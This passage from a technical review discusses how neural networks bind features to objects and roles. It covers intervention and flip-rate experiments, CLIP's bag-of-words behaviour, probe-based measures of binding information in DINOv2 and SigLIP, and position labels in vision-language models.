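Li and Webb's main intervention tests the rule signal, not the rotation. They averaged the activity at the example's third word separately over 1,000 ABA problems and 1,000 ABB problems built from the same words. The difference between the two averages is the direction for the third word's role, A or B. They then took a new ABA problem and, in every layer, subtracted the ABA average at that word and added the ABB average. The *flip rate* is the share of problems where the network then gave exactly the answer the other rule required.

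A high flip rate means that the network has a general signal for the rule and acts on it. The rate depended strongly on how varied the training data were:

| What varied | Least diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |
| Number of different words | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
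| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The first row says little about how a network solves the task, because networks with few examples did not solve new problems at all. The second and third rows are more informative. When every word always had the same role in training, the networks still did nearly perfectly on new problems of that type. They could succeed by learning that certain words are A words and others are B words. Li and Webb then reversed the words' roles. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, while networks with a large one still applied the rule correctly. With 100 words and no fixed roles, networks also solved new problems, but the flip rate was only 5%, so they must have used something other than the general signal. (The comparison in the last row is less clean, because the ten rules also used longer examples.)

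Low diversity sometimes only delayed the signal. With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the network had mastered the task. Network size also affected the timing. With 50 words, the 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate and took about 6.5 times as long to develop the signal. A two-layer network with less than a hundredth of the parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

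### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to binding, since it lets a network match one item's label with another's. Li and Webb removed its useful properties one at a time, using 10,000 words. The flip rate was 100% for the unmodified transformer, for a network with separate MLP weights at every input position, and for one that used the same matrix to compute queries, keys and values. It was about 90% for a network that scored each query and key with a small network instead of an inner product.

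A plain MLP, which has no attention and processes the whole problem as one long vector, had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. The rate fell in the same way as the transformer's when more words had a fixed role. The MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

So a network can learn a general signal for the rule without the transformer's mechanism for matching labels. But the MLP's input already has a separate block of 64 numbers for each position. These blocks amount to a set of slots, which later layers can learn to combine in any way, so the MLP did not have to solve the binding problem from scratch. The flip rate also does not show that the MLP rotates subspaces, and Li and Webb leave open how it carries out the rule.

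They also trained networks to bind entities to attributes. For example, the right continuation of "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The pairings changed from problem to problem, so a network could not memorise the answers. To test for binding IDs, they changed the vector at the final "Bob" from the average for the first entity to the average for the second, or the reverse. They then counted how often the network switched to the other attribute.

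The flip rate was 100% when any word could be an entity or an attribute, and 44% when every word had a fixed type. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five and at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary. An MLP again matched the transformer, at 100%. In the transformer, two heads in the first layer retrieved the label for the pair, and heads in later layers used it to find the attribute, much like the lookbacks in large language models. With only two pairs, however, the label may be no more than "first" or "second", and the test does not distinguish a binding ID from an instruction to choose the other attribute.

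## Where vision models keep binding and where they lose it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It divides an image into small squares (*patches*) and keeps a vector for each one. Objects in different places therefore have separate vectors, as people and countries do in a language model. Such models still match features to the wrong objects. Many networks also compress the whole image into one vector, where the features of different objects can mix.

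### Shared features cause mistakes

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four then-leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always noticed a green circle among red circles, even with 50 distractors. When they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. People show the same pattern when they have to answer quickly.

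The models also described scenes with 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the *feature triplets* in each scene. A feature triplet is a set of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model might wrongly report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

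The errors look more like failed searches, in which a model searches for one feature and finds another object that has it. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found a sign of this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose attention during a search went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. An additive code for the whole scene would not explain the errors, because shared features should then have made guessing easier. Three objects with three different colours and three different shapes have six pairings with the same total, while the triplet has only two, the correct one and a yellow X with two green triangles.

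In a task with three pairs of shapes, GPT-4v named all the features correctly in 85% of problems when all the pairs were in one image and in 100% when each pair had its own image.

Newer models have replaced the ones Campbell and colleagues tested. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that multimodal language models rarely invent objects or leave out relevant ones when they describe a scene. But a model can list the right objects and still mix up their colours. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that most earlier hallucination tests for such models only check whether they report objects that are not in the image, which does not require binding. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested open models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters, so their results do not show how often the strongest models of 2026 misbind.

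### CLIP and the swapped caption

CLIP matches images with captions by the inner product of their vectors. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, paired each image of two objects with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. CLIP scored the correct caption higher 50–56% of the time on three sets of computer-generated images, where guessing would give 50%. It seemed to treat a caption as an unordered set of words.

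The vectors also encoded which attribute belonged to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear probe for each type of object to read its attribute from the vectors, such as the colour of the cube, and tested it on combinations left out of training. The probes were right 95–99% of the time on image vectors and 99–100% on caption vectors. If the vectors had encoded only which two colours were present, and not which object had which, the probes would have been right about half the time.

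CLIP's image and caption vectors can both record which attribute belongs to which object and still fail to match on it, because an inner product only compares them along shared directions. If the image vector records "the square is orange" along one direction and the caption vector records it along a perpendicular one, the pairing adds nothing to the score. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation of the caption vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, and CLIP became better at choosing the correct caption for real photographs. A linear transformation cannot create information, so the caption vectors must already have contained some of the pairing. Other repairs change CLIP's training or add a module for objects, but *ABE-CLIP* (2025) reports that they generalise poorly to unseen combinations.

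### Measuring binding in bits

Two-object scenes are the easiest case. To measure binding in crowded ones, Kording and colleagues describe each scene with two lists. The *feature code* F records which features are present anywhere in the scene, and the *object code* O records which combinations of features are present. If Z is the network's representation, its *binding information* is

> I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

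H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, measured in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose every scene has a square and a circle, and each shape is independently red or blue with equal probability. The four possible scenes are equally likely, so H(O) is 2 bits. An additive code distinguishes scenes with two red objects, two blue objects, or one of each color. The mixed case occurs half the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty about which object is red. H(O | Z) is therefore 0.5 bits, and I(O; Z) is 1.5 bits, or 75% of the maximum, even though the code records no pairings.

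The high score arises because knowing the features already narrows down the objects. Kording and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, which removes the information about features:

> I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

In the example, the additive code also has 1.5 bits of information about F, so the result is zero.

Nobody can calculate H(O | Z) directly for a real network, but a probe can provide a limit. The probe reads Z and assigns a probability to every possible O. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, and

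> probe loss = H(O | Z) + penalty for wrong probabilities

The penalty is never negative, so a poor probe can only underestimate I(O; Z). In the example, a probe that gives both possible pairings a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.5 bits, which equals H(O | Z). A probe that always gives one of them 90% has a loss of 0.87 bits. The estimate of I(O; Z | F), however, can be too high, because a poor feature probe underestimates the amount to subtract.

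### Eighteen objects in one vector

Kording and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Its last layer has one vector for each image patch and another, the *summary token*, for the whole image. Each test image used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and contained 18 of the 36 possible combinations in random, non-overlapping positions. H(O) was 39.9 bits and H(F) was 7.0 bits.

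The probes made a prediction for each of the 64 possible objects in turn, with the correct answers for earlier objects as extra input. The linear probe took a weighted sum of the activity values, the quadratic probe could also multiply pairs of them, and the deep probe was a four-layer network. For the patch vectors, each probe used attention with a learned query to average the patches, then applied a quadratic readout to the result.

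| Vectors | Probe | Binding information recovered | Recovered beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| summary token | linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| summary token | quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| summary token | deep | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| all patches | attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The deep probe had over 40 times as many parameters as the quadratic one but recovered little more information from the summary token, so a quadratic function can extract most of the information that the probes could recover.

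The last column may include some information that is not about pairing. F records whether red is present, but not how many objects are red. The number of objects of each colour and each shape would supply about 20 of the 32.9 bits that remain once F is known, without recording any pairings. But counts probably don't explain much of the summary token's score. A red square is more likely when many objects are red and many are square, so if the token held the counts in a linear form, the linear probe should have recovered far more than 0.8%. Images with the same counts but different pairings would test this properly. Huang and colleagues designed such a set, made up of pairs of images that contain the same features bound into different objects.

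When the probe read the patches, its attention nearly always peaked at the object in question if that object was present. The objects didn't overlap, so a patch mostly had to represent a single object, which even an additive code can do. The score of 92.2% therefore shows that the network keeps each object's colour and shape together at the object's location, but not that one vector can hold several objects.

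The measure also cannot show that a network solves the binding problem for itself. Kording and colleagues prove that no layer can contain more binding information than the layer before it, and the image contains all of it. A network can only preserve this information, lose it or change how easily a simple decoder can read it.

### What a quadratic probe can find

A linear probe can miss a pairing that a representation stores perfectly. Suppose a vector uses two numbers per feature to give the location of the object with that feature, with (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right.

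| Scene | red | blue | square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square left, blue circle right | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| blue circle left, red square right | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| blue square left, red circle right | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| red circle left, blue square right | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The square is red in the first two scenes and blue in the last two. Every number averages 0.5 in both halves of the table, so any weighted sum has the same average for red squares as for blue ones, and no linear probe can separate them. The inner product of the numbers for "red" and the numbers for "square" is 1 in the first two scenes and 0 in the last two, so a quadratic probe separates them perfectly.

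DINOv2's summary token seems to have a structure of this general type. Kording and colleagues tried a quadratic probe that reused its weights, so that red squares and red circles shared the weights for red. The score for an object was then

> score = (U_red · x) · (V_square · x) + constant

where x is the probe's input, and the matrices U_red and V_square each turn it into a short list of numbers. The loss rose by only 2.4 bits, from 22.0 to 24.4, with a sixth of the parameters. The lists might encode places, as in the example, but the result doesn't reveal what they encode.

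The quadratic probe's success is also compatible with orthogonal object subspaces but isn't evidence for them. In the example, the vectors for left and right are perpendicular, so the two objects occupy orthogonal subspaces. If the vector for right were (0.6, 0.8), the subspaces would be 53° apart, but a quadratic probe with different weights would give exactly the same answers. More generally, reversibly stretching the activity can change the angles, and new weights can undo its effect on the probe. Only noise or limits on training would make one arrangement harder to read than another.

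### Crowding, occlusion and small objects

Binding information also depends on the images. Kording and colleagues ran DINOv2 on computer-generated scenes viewed from different camera heights. Using the summary token together with the average of the patches, they recovered 45.0% of the binding information beyond features when objects often hid each other, and 58.7% when they did so least. In CLIP, the share fell as the number of colours and shapes rose from one to seven each. Scenes with more features could also contain more objects, so this experiment does not separate the two effects. The share was higher at finer resolution. With seven colours and seven shapes, it was 47.7% for a CLIP model given images 224 pixels wide and 56.4% with images 336 pixels wide.

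Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026, *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*) tested SigLIP, which matches images with text as CLIP does, on images with one small target among 10 to 50 distractors. Probes had to identify the target's colour and shape in both an image and an altered version, where the target had swapped its colour, its shape or both with another object. These swaps controlled for feature counts by keeping the number of objects of each colour and shape the same.

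Probes of SigLIP's own summary vector got both versions right 3.2% of the time, and probes of the average of all patches 3.5%, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A probe that used one learned query to choose patches reached 93.5%. All the probes were nearly perfect when the target was alone.

Averaging the patches dilutes the target. If an edit changes 4 of the 729 patches, the average moves by only 4/729, about 0.5%, of the typical change in those four, while every distractor still affects it. The two global vectors also scored about 35 points below the learned query when all the shapes were black and the probe only had to find the one circle or triangle, so the loss is not specific to pairing.

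The difference was smaller but still clear in photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked about the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animal above and the animal below. Probes of the global vectors got both colours right about 4% of the time, compared with 17% for a probe that used the question to choose patches. Even a probe given the target's location reached only 33%, partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

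These results show what a decoder can recover, but Kording and colleagues caution that the network itself may be unable to use the information that they decoded with probes. CLIP's failure with swapped captions is an example.

### Do patches know which object they belong to?

A large object covers many patches, so a network also has to group those patches together. Greff and colleagues call this segregation, and it comes before pairing colours with shapes. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object. A quadratic probe of DINOv2-Large was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". The best accuracy was 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of images. The information about which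 patches belong together therefore depends on how a network was trained, not just on its architecture.

Li and colleagues found that linear probes did much worse, but those probes could not have captured whether two patches belong to the same object, because they scored each patch separately and added the two scores. If patches 1 and 2 belong to one object and patches 3 and 4 to another, the scores of the two matching pairs add up to the same total as those of the mismatched pairs 1–3 and 2–4, so the probe cannot score both matching pairs above both mismatched pairs.

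The binding signal was strongest in the middle and later-middle layers of DINOv2. When Li and colleagues showed the model an image with several similar red cars, the middle layers largely separated the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them. With four identical cars, three directions were enough to separate the differences between their patches, so the signal occupies a small subspace.

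The network seems to use this signal, though the evidence is limited. Attention between patches correlated only modestly with the probe's scores (0.16 and 0.20 in two layers). Shuffling the part of each vector that the probe reads lowered accuracy at outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%, and replacing it with the average for the correct object raised accuracy to 37.0%. The shuffled part may also contain other information, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the signal improves performance.

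The signal may also represent something less than object identity. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's probability of "same object" changes with the distance d between two patches of one object. It fell roughly as

> P(same | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

In one test with DINOv3, the average probability fell from 0.69 for nearby patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, with λ about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. In a second set of photographs, it fell by a similar amount for objects of different sizes, so distance mattered more than size. Some decline is expected because nearby patches tend to look alike.

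The probes also correctly separated two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than objects of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or size. With a simple measure of patch similarity, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. A strong "same object" score may therefore partly reflect closeness or shared class, which would not help a network tell two identical cars apart.

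### Using position as a label

Vision-language models can avoid much of this difficulty by using an object's position as its label. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studies how Qwen2-VL-7B finishes a caption that describes every object in an image except one. Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 compute the missing object's position, and other heads in layers 21 to 27 use it to retrieve the object's colour and shape from its image patches. The position works like a binding ID in a language model, except that it comes from the layout of the image.

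To test whether the model uses position labels, Assouel and colleagues showed it four objects in a square and asked for the colour of one. They swapped the position labels of two objects in the attention keys, using average differences as Feng and Steinhardt did for binding IDs. The model then named the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides that the model uses the labels.

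The position labels were weaker when objects shared features:

| Arrangement | Accuracy, distinct features | Accuracy, shared features | Shared features, position replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

For the last column, Assouel and colleagues replaced the vector at the end of the caption with its average over images that had distinct features and the same missing position. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The replacement vector supplied the position to read from, so the improvement suggests that the patches still held the right features and that the model had often read from the wrong position. The monkeys that reported the wrong colour from a largely correct memory seem to have failed in a similar way.

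Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to look at objects one at a time and write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. They trained other copies to answer directly. Both versions learned to find a target that appeared once among 50 objects, but only the version that wrote down coordinates still succeeded when the target appeared several times, even though this should have made the task easier. After training on a counting task with up to 10 objects, that version also generalised to 11–15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero for larger counts.

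Writing the objects down gives each one its own text tokens, so the model no longer has to compare them all in a single step. The written answers also gave the model every object's colour and shape during training, which direct answers did not, so this extra information may explain part of the advantage. Haputhanthri and colleagues note that this training needs a prepared list of objects for each image, which would be hard to provide for a wide range of tasks.

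### Which directions are orthogonal?

Huang and colleagues looked for binding in the geometry itself, proposing a score based on the *principal angles* between subspaces for different concepts. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If all the angles are 90°, the subspaces are orthogonal. They also proposed to validate the score with probes. Validation matters because, as in the theory of Johnston and colleagues, an angle alone does not show how reliably a code binds.

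It also matters what each subspace represents. Uselis and colleagues measured the angles between directions for different features, such as colour and shape, in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models. They found each feature's direction by averaging the vectors of all images that shared a value, such as red, and comparing the averages for different values. Directions for different features were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Adding up one pattern per feature explained about 40–60% of the variance in the relevant part of the activity. Networks that fitted this sum better were also better at recognising features in unseen combinations.

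These results support the claim that orthogonal features help a network generalise, but they provide little evidence about binding. The four-unit code for juice offers meets both conditions perfectly, since it is additive and its directions for side and value are perpendicular. Moving an offer from right to left changes the activity by (1, −1, 0, 0), and raising its value changes it by (0, 0, 1, −1). Yet the activity does not indicate which side has the better offer. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that describing an image as a list of features does not capture how attributes bind to objects.

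Researchers could look for orthogonal *object* subspaces by changing the left object's colour from red to blue, then doing the same to the right object, and measuring the angle between the two resulting changes in the summary vector.
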